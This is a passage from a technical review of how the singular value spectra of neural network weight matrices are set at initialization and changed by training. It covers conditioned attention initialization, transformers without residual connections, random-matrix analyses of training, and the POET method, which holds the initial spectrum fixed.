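In each row, the difference in final accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs of the orthogonal version. There could still be a small difference in training speed early on, which final accuracy doesn't measure.

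This is roughly what one would expect from how such networks start. According to *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020), normalization initially shrinks each branch relative to the identity path by a factor on the order of the square root of the network's depth. The same paper trains deep residual networks without normalization by multiplying each branch by a learnable number, which it recommends starting at zero. Every block then starts as exactly the identity, whatever the spectra of the matrices in its branch.

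A nonlinearity that normalizes signals can have a similar effect. SeLU is designed to keep the size of signals steady from layer to layer. *A Comprehensive and Modularized Statistical Framework for Gradient Norm Equality* (2020) found no significant advantage of orthogonal over Gaussian weights in networks with SeLU. Adjusting a parameter of SeLU to suit a 32-layer network raised test accuracy by about 0.4 points with either kind of weights.

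### Conditioned initialization for attention

*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that flat spectra help ordinary transformers. Each head in an attention layer has its own query and key matrices, which produce the attention scores, and a value matrix, which determines what information a token receives from the others. Conditioned initialization gives every query and key matrix random directions and singular values of 1, as in uniform-spectrum initialization. Each value matrix starts as a rectangular identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

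The aim is to lower the condition number of the attention Jacobian. This is not the input-output Jacobian, because it contains the derivatives of a head's output with respect to its weights. Let $\kappa$ denote a condition number, $X$ the matrix of token vectors, $A$ the matrix of attention weights and $\Lambda$ the derivative of the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights. Saratchandran and Lucey derive the bound

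$$\kappa(J)\le\kappa(X)^3\,\kappa(\Lambda)\,\kappa(W_V)\big(\kappa(W_Q)+\kappa(W_K)\big)+\kappa(X)\,\kappa(A).$$

Setting the condition numbers of the three weight matrices to 1 makes the first term as small as these matrices allow. But the paper acknowledges that a smaller upper bound does not prove that the Jacobian is better conditioned. The theory also has a gap. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so $\Lambda$ always has a singular value of zero. Under the paper's definition, $\Lambda$ therefore has no finite condition number, and the bound is useful only if one excludes the zero.

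Even with that repair, the method has little room to improve each matrix's condition number. For token vectors with 768 entries and heads of size 64, standard initialization gives singular values between about 0.39 and 0.71, a condition number of 1.8, so the first term of the bound can fall by a factor of at most about 3.3. The method also raises the root-mean-square singular value from 0.55 to 1, which makes the initial attention scores about three times larger for inputs of standard size.

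The paper gives every head the same initial value matrix, so if there are 12 heads, they all initially pass on the same 64 entries of each token vector. Each head's matrix has a condition number of 1, but together they form a 768-by-768 matrix with 64 singular values of about 3.5 and 704 of zero. The residual connection still carries the other entries forward, but because the combined matrix is singular, it is hard to attribute the results to better conditioning of the layer as a whole.

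The measured gains are nevertheless consistent. Saratchandran and Lucey compare their method with the default and with mimetic initialization, which imitates weight patterns found in trained attention layers. The table gives test accuracies for the image models, with ImageNet-1k as the large dataset, and perplexities for GPT-2.

| Model and data | Default | Mimetic | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
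| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 80.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet-1k | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1k | 83.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| ViT-Tiny, Pets | 26.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-2 with 472M parameters, TinyStories | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.20 |
| GPT-2 with 472M parameters, WikiText-103 | 44.2 | 43.8 | 42.7 |

On ImageNet-1k, models with conditioned initialization matched the final accuracy of models with default initialization after 20 to 30 percent less training. The average condition number of the attention Jacobian was also lower during training in the image and text models for which the paper reports it. Loss was about 0.03 lower on WikiText and about 0.08 lower on TinyStories. Models with more than a billion parameters also improved, but they were too large for their datasets and overfitted under every initialization.

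The training settings came from the original papers on each architecture, whose designers chose them for the default initialization. The learning rate was not retuned for the new weights, and the tables don't report variation between runs. The DeiT-B result suggests that larger attention scores aren't the whole explanation for the gains. The version used here normalizes its queries and keys, which cancels the scale of the query and key matrices in the forward pass, but it gained about as much as the other models. The new value matrices could still be responsible. When Saratchandran and Lucey changed only some of the three types of matrices, training was less stable and the gains were smaller.

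On the small Pets dataset, mimetic initialization did exactly as well as the conditioned version, although it doesn't aim for equal singular values. Both seem to give the model a helpful starting structure that it may not be able to learn from a small dataset.

By contrast, the earlier *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) reports that setting both the value and output matrices of attention to the identity made training slightly worse in transformers with residual connections. The suggested reason is that the attention branch then starts out correlated with the identity path and interferes with it. Conditioned initialization keeps the output matrix random, which may be why it avoids the problem.

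### Transformers without residual connections

Without residual connections, training depends more on the initial weights. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) notes that the usual standard deviation of 0.02 relies on the identity path dominating early training. Removing the path without adjusting the initial weights therefore mixes the effect of the missing path with the effect of an unsuitable initialization. The study's first attempt to measure sensitivity to initialization was confounded.

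*Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention in image transformers fails catastrophically without a residual connection, while other components still train reasonably well. The spectrum of the attention matrix $A$ may explain this. The entries of $A$ are positive and each row sums to 1, so it replaces every token's vector with a weighted average over tokens. When the initial scores are small, the weights are almost equal, and $A$ has one singular value near 1 and the rest near zero. After a few layers, all tokens have nearly the same vector. Orthogonal weight matrices can't prevent this, because $A$ itself removes the differences between tokens.

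In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the standard transformer beat the versions without residual connections on every downstream task after equal training. Ji and colleagues estimated that those versions needed about five times as many training steps to catch up. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* recovered much of the lost training speed in attention by initializing the value and output matrices as random orthogonal matrices and shrinking the updates to them. The benefit therefore depended both on the matrices' initial values and on keeping the matrices close to those values.

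Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, later trained image transformers without residual connections, leaving the rest of the architecture unchanged and initializing the attention weights in a new way. The value and output matrices start as scaled orthogonal matrices whose product is close to a multiple of the identity, and each head's query and key matrices start almost equal. A token's query then matches its own key better than most others, so each token mostly attends to itself and $A$ starts closer to the identity. With a second-order optimizer, which uses correlations between gradient entries to reshape each update, these models converged as quickly as standard ones and classified images with comparable accuracy.

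Ji and colleagues say this method struggles beyond about 12 layers. For 24-layer language models, they use orthogonal weights throughout, the second-order optimizer KL Shampoo, and a depth-dependent factor that controls how sharply attention focuses. KL Shampoo, like Muon, should disturb orthogonal weights less than Adam does. In a simplified model, the gap between the bounds on this disturbance grows with layer width. They also found in their experiments that models without residual connections became harder to train with AdamW as depth increased.

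After 50,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens of web text, the model without residual connections averaged 43.5 percent on eight reasoning benchmarks. Standard models averaged 45.2 percent with KL Shampoo and 44.9 percent with AdamW. When Ji and colleagues stored weights and internal signals with only 8 bits per number, the model without residual connections scored highest, at 42.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the standard model with KL Shampoo and 36.9 percent for the one with AdamW. Its internal signals contained fewer extreme values, so rounding did less damage. The main comparison doesn't include a model without residual connections that starts from Gaussian weights, so the contribution of the orthogonal start is unknown.

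The new model's slow training is a serious drawback. It ran 1.7 training steps per second, compared with 4.8 for the standard model with AdamW. Switching the new model to Muon raised its speed to 4.6 steps per second but gave a higher final loss.

Another approach changes the attention matrix itself. Zhang and Martens (2026), in *Orthogonal Self-Attention*, compute it from the matrices of queries $Q$ and keys $K$ as

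$$A=e^S,\qquad S=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}\big(QK^\top-KQ^\top\big),$$

where $d$ is the size of a head and $\alpha$ is a learnable number. Exchanging rows and columns turns $S$ into $-S$, so $A^\top=e^{-S}$ is the inverse of $A$, and $A$ is orthogonal. All its singular values equal 1 throughout training, and it can't average the tokens into a single vector.

The weights also need a suitable start. Zhang and Martens choose orthonormal columns for the query and key matrices taken together, random matrices with equal nonzero singular values for the values and outputs, and a small $\alpha$, so that $A$ is close to the identity. If $A$ is exactly orthogonal, the condition number of the layer's input-output Jacobian, counting only nonzero singular values, is at most

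$$\frac{1+C\alpha}{1-C\alpha}$$

for some constant $C$, as long as $C\alpha<1$. With $C\alpha=0.05$, for example, the limit is about 1.11.

So far the evidence is limited to MNIST. Without residual connections or normalization, the new model matched the test performance of a standard image transformer and came close to its training speed. It outperformed a standard transformer with only the residual connections removed. All models used AdamW with the same settings. The new attention mechanism and the new initialization were introduced together, so the gain can't be attributed to either one alone. In its current form, the mechanism doesn't suit language models that generate text one token at a time, because each token would receive information from later ones.

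## What ordinary training does to the initial spectrum

In most experiments, researchers judge an initial spectrum by loss or accuracy after thousands of updates, when training has already changed the weights. Training a language model changes the whole spectrum, while in image classifiers with ten classes, most singular values keep nearly their initial distribution and a few large ones separate from the rest.

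### How one update moves a singular value

A singular value can be written as $s_k=u_k^\top Wv_k$, where $v_k$ is its input direction and $u_k$ its output direction. If an update adds a small matrix $\Delta W$, then to first order

$$\Delta s_k\approx u_k^\top\,\Delta W\,v_k.$$

The update also turns $u_k$ and $v_k$ slightly, but this doesn't affect the singular value to first order. Both vectors have length 1, so a small turn only adds a perpendicular component to each, and $W$ maps vectors perpendicular to $v_k$ to outputs perpendicular to $u_k$. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient matrix $G$, the singular value therefore changes by $-\eta\,u_k^\top Gv_k$ to first order. It grows if increasing it, with $u_k$ and $v_k$ fixed, would lower the loss.

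If we add 0.1 to the top right entry of the 2-by-2 matrix from the start, which has singular values 2 and 0.5, the formula predicts a change of $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ in the larger value and $0.1\times(-0.8)\times0.8=-0.064$ in the smaller one. This gives new values of 2.036 and 0.436, compared with exact values of 2.037 and 0.437.

### Outliers and the bulk

A gradient descent update from a single example has only one nonzero singular value, $\theta$. Suppose the update is added to a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix whose singular values range from almost 0 to 2, and that its singular vectors are unrelated to the matrix's. Its component along a typical pair of the matrix's singular vectors is then about $\theta/1000$. With $\theta=1$, that is about half the average gap between the matrix's neighboring singular values.

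Even a very large $\theta$ can't move most of the singular values much further. After adding a matrix with one nonzero singular value, the $k$-th largest value still lies between the old $(k+1)$-th and $(k-1)$-th values. Only the largest value has no upper limit, because there is no old value above it. If the total change over training has $r$ nonzero singular values, each singular value of the weights moves by at most $r$ places in the old order, and at most $r$ can rise above the old maximum.

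In the Gaussian example, the largest value breaks away only if the update is strong enough. It stays near 2 when $\theta$ is at most 1 and rises to $\theta+1/\theta$ above that, so $\theta=3$ gives 3.33. Mathematicians call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The values that break away are called outliers, and the rest form the bulk. An orthogonal matrix has no such threshold. If its singular values all equal 1, an update with $\theta=0.5$ raises one of them to 1.28, while the same update does not visibly change the Gaussian spectrum.

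Early measurements matched the picture of a few outliers above a random bulk. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10. Before training, the spectrum of the second hidden layer followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. After training, the bulk still followed it with similar parameters, but some larger singular values had appeared. The entries of most singular vectors still looked like Gaussian noise, especially for small singular values. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the network stores what it learned in these few directions. They found similar patterns in AlexNet and VGG19, two large image networks of the 2010s. Earlier researchers had described the large singular values by a power law, but Thamm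 and colleagues used a more careful estimate and found no power law in any of these networks.

A spectrum can still look random after training has changed it. Thamm and colleagues fitted the scale of the bulk to the trained weights, and one of their main tests used only the gaps between neighboring singular values, which follow the same law in many kinds of random matrix. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) similarly estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value of the trained matrix, so uniform growth of the whole spectrum would create no outliers.

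Weights can also stay Gaussian without staying independent. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, compared the weight matrices of many networks trained on MNIST with two statistical models. Independent Gaussian entries described the matrices well at initialization but poorly after training. A 13-parameter Gaussian model that allows nonzero means and correlations between entries fitted well throughout. A good Gaussian fit to the entries doesn't imply that the spectrum keeps its shape, since even a small common mean can produce one very large singular value.

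*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) predicts when outliers appear. It expresses the trained weights of a layer as the initial random matrix plus one term $g\phi^\top$ for every example in every batch, where $\phi$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. The standard BBP formula requires these vectors to be independent of the random matrix, but in a real network they depend on it because signals and gradients have already passed through the initial weights. The paper derives an equation that includes this dependence and gives the position of every outlier. If the width goes to infinity while the batch size and number of steps stay fixed, the bulk keeps exactly its initial Marchenko-Pastur shape.

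Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. After thousands of steps, convolutional residual networks had a finite number of outliers and an unshifted bulk, and the outliers moved in much the same way at width 256 as at width 2,048. These networks used µP, the scaling rules that keep feature learning independent of width. In linear networks, the first outlier appeared at a far more consistent time across widths under µP than under the neural tangent parametrization.

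### Noisy gradients and repulsion

A gradient from a batch of $B$ examples differs from the gradient over all the data by a random error of typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt B$. Aarts and colleagues model the effect of these errors on the squared singular values $x_i$. At each step,

$$x_i\;\to\;x_i+\eta K_i+\frac{\eta^2}{B}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{g_i^2}{x_i-x_j}+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt B}\sqrt2\,g_iz_i,$$

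where $K_i$ is the pull of the average gradient, $g_i$ the strength of the noise for a single example and $z_i$ a Gaussian number with variance 1. The last term makes each value wander at random, and the sum pushes neighboring values apart. Physicists call this process Dyson Brownian motion.

The repulsion comes from noise that mixes two singular directions. Suppose a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has $x_1>x_2$ on the diagonal and a small number $\epsilon$ in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are about $x_1+\epsilon^2/(x_1-x_2)$ and $x_2-\epsilon^2/(x_1-x_2)$. These are further apart than $x_1$ and $x_2$ whatever the sign of $\epsilon$, so random errors of both signs add to the separation.

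The model predicts that learning rate and batch size affect the final distribution only through their ratio. At each step, the pull toward a preferred value is proportional to $\eta$ and the variance added by noise is proportional to $\eta^2/B$, so the two balance when the variance of $x_i$ is proportional to $\eta/B$. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore doubles the standard deviation of $x_i$, unless the batch size is also quadrupled.

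Aarts and colleagues tested this on restricted Boltzmann machines with 10-by-10 weight matrices and a target spectrum containing four pairs of equal values. They trained 7,500 machines for each setting, with learning rates $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes $B$ from 4 to 64. The average gap within a pair grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta/B}$, as predicted, so the machines never learned the equal values exactly. A second test, in which a 2-by-2 matrix learned to copy another, gave a similar result, but the researchers had to add noise by hand because the natural noise faded as training converged.

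In this model, sufficiently long training erases the initial spectrum, because the balanced distribution does not depend on the initial weights. How long that takes depends on the loss. In the Boltzmann machine, each singular value approaches equilibrium at a rate given by the curvature of its potential, the function whose slope is the pull on that value. If the loss hardly depends on a singular value, the pull on it is weak and its initial size can last much longer.

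Noise distorts a uniform spectrum more than it distorts the spectrum of a Gaussian matrix. Suppose random errors accumulate into an independent Gaussian matrix with a tenth of the weights' Frobenius norm. Adding this noise to a large orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1, spreads those values from about 0.86 to 1.14. Adding it to a Gaussian weight matrix produces another Gaussian matrix, so the spectrum keeps its shape and the singular values grow by only 0.5 percent.

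In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) derived a similar equation for the singular values themselves, in which the gradient enters through the first-order term $-\eta\,u_k^\top Gv_k$. They used it to predict the eight largest singular values of a layer in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions followed the measured values closely for about 300 batches and then began to deviate. They suspect the deviation comes from their assumption that noise is equally strong in all directions, which is known to be false for real gradients.

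The bulk of a spectrum can still look random after training has changed it. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) used AdamW to train a transformer language model with only 210,000 parameters, whose attention matrices each have 64 rows and 16 columns. They repeated the training at least 50 times to estimate the statistical uncertainty. By the end, 15 to 25 percent of the squared singular values of the key matrices, or two to four per matrix, lay in a tail outside the fitted Marchenko-Pastur curve. The curve's variance parameter had risen from 1/3 to closer to 1, by an amount that depended on the layer. If it reached 1, the bulk singular values were about 1.7 times their initial size, and two thirds of the variance behind them came from training.

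The gaps between neighboring values still matched random-matrix theory in this model, even though the spectrum had clearly changed. The same match in the image networks of Thamm and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the initial values survived training. Stronger evidence is that the fitted bulk there kept similar parameters. The Swansea-led team did not test whether the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters in the transformer, because AdamW's adaptive steps complicate the prediction.

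### Early settling in language models

In larger language models, the shape of the spectrum settles long before the weights do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, separate shape from scale by dividing the singular values by their sum. If $\Sigma_t$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values at step $t$, the singular distribution and its change per step are

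$$\hat\Sigma_t=\frac{\Sigma_t}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t)},\qquad \Delta_t=\big\|\hat\Sigma_{t+1}-\hat\Sigma_t\big\|_F.$$

They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and Llama models with 0.5 and 2 billion. In all four, the cosine similarity between the current and final singular values quickly approached 1, while the weight matrices were still far from their final state. In the smallest model, $\Delta_t$ peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. $\Delta_t$ then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss began a long, slow decline.

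For a 768-by-768 Gaussian matrix, $\hat\Sigma$ has a Frobenius norm of about 0.04. A change of 0.01 in one step is therefore about 25% of the norm, while a change of 0.0001 is about 0.25%. Most of the reshaping happens early, and the comparison with the *final* spectrum does not show that the initial spectrum persisted through it.

Cosine similarity also exaggerates the contrast between spectrum and weights. Singular values are never negative and are sorted by size, so even very different spectra can score high. The spectrum of a large square Gaussian matrix has a similarity of 0.85 to a flat spectrum, while two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity near 0.

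Zhang and colleagues explain the settling by the growth of the weights. The singular values, listed in order, can't change by more than the weight matrix does, as measured by the Frobenius norm. Dividing by their sum then gives, for a $d$-by-$d$ matrix whose norm is growing,

$$\Delta_t\le\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\,\eta\,\|G_t\|_F}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t)}.$$

The same step therefore changes the shape of a larger matrix less. The theorem covers a single attention layer trained by full-batch gradient descent, and it assumes that the weights keep growing and that their condition numbers stay bounded.

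They also prove that, under further assumptions, a small $\Delta_t$ limits how fast the loss can fall. A settled spectrum would therefore go with slow learning, but their experiments make it doubtful that one causes the other. When they cut the learning rate of the smallest model tenfold, $\Delta_t$ fell at once and the loss began to drop again. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama model, weight decay raised $\Delta_t$ and yet led to a lower final loss. The researchers treat $\Delta_t$ as a description of training, not a measure of performance.

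### Spectra under AdamW and Muon

Qiu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter Llama model with AdamW for 50,000 steps and computed the singular values of every weight matrix every 5,000 steps. They stopped when the spectral norm had leveled off. Large singular values grew well beyond the initial spectrum. Under POET, which fixes the spectrum by design, the singular values barely changed.

In the same study, Muon kept the average entropy of the spectra, which is higher when the singular values are more equal, above that of AdamW. This fits how the optimizers work, since Muon gives every direction of an update nearly the same strength, while an AdamW update can concentrate on a few.

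A fall in entropy does not show which part of the spectrum changed. If one singular value in a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix grows to account for 20 percent of the sum of squared singular values, the entropy falls from 0.93 to 0.81 even if the other 999 stay the same.

Muon may well produce fewer outliers while changing the bulk more, so its higher entropy also doesn't mean that more of the initial spectrum is preserved. For example, suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix receives an update with a spectral norm of 0.02 and random singular vectors. If the update's singular values are all equal, as in Muon, a typical singular value of the weights moves by about 0.0006. If only one of the update's singular values is nonzero, the typical movement is about 0.00002.

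Zhang and colleagues found that after the early phase, $\Delta_t$ was about ten times smaller with Muon than with Adam, at roughly 0.0001 against 0.001. Step size could explain much of this difference. The learning rates were almost the same, 0.0020 for Muon and 0.0018 for Adam, but they can produce steps of very different sizes. In a 768-by-768 matrix, an Adam step that moves every weight by 0.0018 has a Frobenius norm of 1.4, while a Muon step with all singular values at 0.0020 has a norm of 0.06, unless the implementation rescales it.

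### How much of the initial spectrum remains

How training changes the initial spectrum seems to depend on the task. Lauditi and colleagues found that their description of the spectrum as a fixed bulk with a few outliers did not hold for a residual network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Relative to the Marchenko-Pastur curve, the bulk shifted toward smaller values and a tail grew beyond the upper edge. The change was more pronounced in six-layer GPT-style models trained on 4 billion tokens, at all widths from 192 to 1,536.

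They suggest that the number of outputs explains the difference. In a linear network, every gradient reaches a hidden layer through the output layer, so one update can have at most as many nonzero singular values as there are outputs. With ten classes, an update leaves most of a wide layer's spectrum nearly unchanged. A language model with about 50,000 possible tokens and a width of 768 has no such limit, so a single step can change every singular value. Their calculation covers only one training step of a linear network, and the experiments differ in data and architecture as well as in the number of outputs, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

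In ten-class image networks, nearly the whole bulk keeps its initial scale and shape, and the changes are at the top of the spectrum. In language models, any part of the spectrum can change. In the small transformer trained by the Swansea-led team, the lower 75 to 85 percent of the key matrices' spectra kept a random-looking shape but grew in scale. Lauditi and colleagues found that in GPT-style models the shape of the bulk changed too.

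Even when the distribution of singular values survives training, the singular vectors can rotate, so a given direction may not keep its singular value. POET learns entirely through such rotations, which leave the singular values unchanged.

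## Training with the initial spectrum held fixed

An ordinary optimizer changes the singular values of the weights, so the initial spectrum can affect the finished model only through its effect on training. POET keeps the initial singular values throughout training, so the initialization determines how strongly each matrix in the finished model can stretch its inputs. POET's rotations can't correct a poor choice of initial spectrum.

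### How POET works

POET writes each weight matrix as $W=RW_0P$. The random matrix $W_0$ stays as it is, and training adjusts the orthogonal matrices $R$ and $P$. Both start as the identity, so the network starts out the same as an ordinary one. If $W_0=USV^\top$, then

$$W=(RU)\,S\,(V^\top P).$$

Products of orthogonal matrices are orthogonal, so this is a singular value decomposition of $W$ with the same $S$. Training can therefore change the singular vectors but not the singular values. For the 2-by-2 matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5 from the first section, choosing $R=U^\top$ and $P=V$ gives $\operatorname{diag}(2,0.5)$, but no choice of $R$ and $P$ gives $\operatorname{diag}(2,1)$. After training, the three factors can be multiplied into one ordinary weight matrix, so the model runs as fast as any other of the same design.

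Learning $R$ and $P$ in full would require many parameters. An $m$-by-$m$ orthogonal matrix has $m(m-1)/2$ independent parameters, so the two rotations of a 512-by-1,376 matrix have about 1.08 million, while the matrix has 705,000 weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore learn small rotations, one set at a time. The fully stochastic version of POET picks a random subset of the coordinates and rotates only within it. The block-stochastic version shuffles all the coordinates, divides them into blocks and gives each block its own rotation. For a 512-by-1,280 matrix and blocks of 256, the block-stochastic version uses 228,480 parameters, about a third of the number of weights.

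Each small rotation comes from a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top=-Q$, whose entries above the diagonal can take any values. The Cayley transform turns it into an orthogonal matrix, and a truncated Neumann series replaces the inverse, which is slow and numerically unstable to compute:

$$(I+Q)(I-Q)^{-1}\approx(I+Q)(I+Q+Q^2+\dots+Q^k).$$

The truncated version equals the exact rotation multiplied by $I-Q^{k+1}$, so it also stretches slightly. Suppose $Q$ has entries $q$ and $-q$ in one plane and zeros elsewhere. With $k=1$, the approximation stretches that plane by a factor of $1+q^2$, which is 1 percent for a rotation of 11 degrees ($q=0.1$). With $k=5$, the stretch is one part in a million. The errors with $k=1$ compound because they never shrink anything, and repeating a 1 percent stretch 1,500 times would multiply a singular value by about 3 million. In a 130-million-parameter model, training with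 $k=1$ failed to converge. Perplexity improved from 22.56 with $k=2$ to 20.19 with $k=5$.

Every few hundred steps, the program merges the current rotations into the stored weight matrix by multiplication, resets them to the identity and draws new random coordinates. This lets small rotations build up into large ones while keeping $Q$ small enough for the series to be accurate, but it also makes any accumulated stretching error permanent. In a 60-million-parameter model, perplexity was 30.29 with merges every 5 steps, 25.37 with merges every 200, 25.31 every 400 and 25.58 every 1,600.

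Qiu and colleagues prove that enough random factors can produce any rotation. For a 512-by-512 rotation and subsets of 256 coordinates, their proof requires more than 25,000 factors, but a run of 300,000 steps with a merge every 200 steps has only 1,500. They estimate heuristically that fewer than 100 are enough, so using small rotations probably restricts the final model very little.

They also measured how far the rotations go, using the cosine of the angle between a random vector $v$ and $Rv$, which is close to $\operatorname{tr}(R)/m$ in high dimensions. In a run with full-size rotations and no merging, this cosine fell from 1 to between 0.60 and 0.65 (an angle of about 50 degrees) for every matrix, then stayed there for most of training while perplexity kept improving. If the rotations were unrelated to $W_0$, the final weights would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the initial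 ones. POET's final matrices may therefore keep some of their initial directions as well as their initial singular values.

### Language models with up to 3 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama models on C4, a cleaned collection of web text. The table gives validation perplexities for AdamW, for fully stochastic POET with half of the coordinates in each subset, and for block-stochastic POET with blocks of 256.

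| Model | Training tokens | AdamW | POET, random halves | POET, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 30 billion | 26.68 | 25.37 | 25.29 |
| 130M | 40 billion | 20.82 | 19.94 | 19.88 |
| 350M | 40 billion | 16.78 | 15.95 | 16.27 |
| 1.3B | 50 billion | 14.73 | 13.70 | 14.56 |

The largest gap in validation loss is about 0.07, at 1.3 billion parameters. In that model, the block version adjusts 118 million parameters at a time, compared with 1.21 billion for AdamW. But the finished models have about the same number of weights, and repeated merging changes all of them. Smaller blocks did worse than AdamW at every model size.

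After the first rapid improvement, POET learned more slowly than AdamW, but it overtook AdamW late in training. In the smallest model, AdamW stayed behind even when trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Qiu and colleagues chose AdamW's learning rate from seven candidates but used no warmup (the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training). Its absence may have held AdamW back.

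The original program also needed more memory than AdamW, because it computed $RW_0P$ explicitly and stored the result for the backward pass. *POET-X* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the factors to the layer's input one after another. It also processes the blocks in parallel and stores only half of each $Q$, since the other half is its negative. For a layer of the size used in an 8-billion-parameter model, the time for a forward and backward pass fell from 10.59 to 1.38 milliseconds. The version of POET-X that uses the least memory can train an 8-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, using about 26 gigabytes for short texts.

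In the POET-X experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 60 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.05 with POET-X and blocks of 512, 12.69 with AdamW, and 11.45 with Muon. With blocks of 256, POET-X scored 12.76, slightly worse than AdamW. Qiu and colleagues took Muon's settings from its public code and searched for the best learning rate only for AdamW, so Muon's lead is unlikely to come from better tuning. Training with a fixed random spectrum can therefore compete with ordinary training, but Muon got the best result without one.

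### Comparing the four initialization schemes

To choose an initialization for POET, Qiu and colleagues trained the 60-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with each of four schemes. The table adds the root-mean-square singular values of the model's matrices under each scheme. A Llama MLP has two matrices that widen the token vector, from 512 to 1,376 entries in this model, and one that narrows it again. The values for normalized Gaussian initialization are calculated on the assumption that a neuron's weights are the ones that produce one output.

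| Scheme | Attention | MLP, widening | MLP, narrowing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 25.37 |
| Xavier | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 25.79 |
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 26.22 |
| Uniform spectrum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.29 |

AdamW scored 26.68. POET did better than AdamW with all three Gaussian schemes and worse with the uniform spectrum. The best and worst schemes differ by 0.073 in validation loss, more than the 0.050 between AdamW and the best version of POET.

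The three Gaussian schemes produce spectra of nearly the same shape, so their ranking is evidence about the effect of scale. Standard initialization has the smallest singular values everywhere and the highest perplexity. Xavier and normalized initialization give the attention matrices the same scale, so the difference between them must come from the MLP or from chance. A Llama MLP multiplies the outputs of its two widening matrices, so the size of its output depends roughly on the product of the scales of all three MLP matrices. This product is about 2.7 for normalized initialization, 1.8 for Xavier and 0.4 for standard.

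With AdamW, a larger initial matrix also changes less, relative to its size, at a given learning rate. This effect mostly disappears in POET. The optimizer adjusts the entries of $Q$ by amounts that hardly depend on gradient size, so one step turns a large matrix by about the same angle as a small one. The Gaussian comparison therefore tests scale more cleanly than a similar comparison under AdamW would.

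The uniform scheme differs from normalized Gaussian initialization in both shape and scale, so its poor result doesn't isolate the effect of a flat spectrum. The scales differ only in the two widening matrices, where the uniform scheme's singular values are smaller by a factor of 1.64. The uniform scheme has a larger scale than the standard scheme in every matrix, yet its perplexity is more than a point higher. If a larger scale helps, as the Gaussian results suggest, Gaussian initialization at the uniform scheme's scale should give a perplexity of around 26. The shape of the spectrum is therefore a likely cause of at least part of the uniform scheme's deficit.

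That estimate matches scales by the root-mean-square singular value, which is doubtful in POET. If the singular values of a square Gaussian matrix have a root mean square of 1, they range from nearly 0 to 2, and learned rotations can align important inputs with the matrix's strongest directions. A flat matrix of the same scale leaves the length of every input unchanged, regardless of the rotations. The best scale for a flat matrix could therefore be higher, perhaps closer to 2.

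The evidence is also thin. Qiu and colleagues report one perplexity per scheme and no measure of variation between runs. They list only one learning rate, 0.001, for this version of POET and describe a search only for AdamW. The results for merge intervals of 200 and 400 steps differ by only 0.06, which suggests that random variation is small compared with how much worse the uniform scheme performs. The 0.42 gap between Xavier and normalized initialization is less certain.

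The simplest control would be to multiply the flat widening matrices by 1.64, so that every flat matrix has the same Frobenius norm as its normalized Gaussian counterpart. A better experiment would train flat and Gaussian matrices at several scales, tune the learning rate for each, repeat the runs with different random seeds and compare the best results. It could also test spectra between flat and Gaussian, made by raising the singular values of a Gaussian matrix to a power between 0 and 1 and then restoring its Frobenius norm. If perplexity rose steadily as the power approached 0, that would be strong evidence that flatness was the problem.

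### Lost expressiveness

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a uniform spectrum limits what the model can express. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, prove a formula that helps to measure this loss. If $T$ is a target matrix, and both sets of singular values are in order of size, the closest matrix to $T$ with the spectrum of $W_0$ is at distance

$$\min_{R,P}\|T-RW_0P\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(s_i(T)-s_i(W_0)\big)^2}.$$

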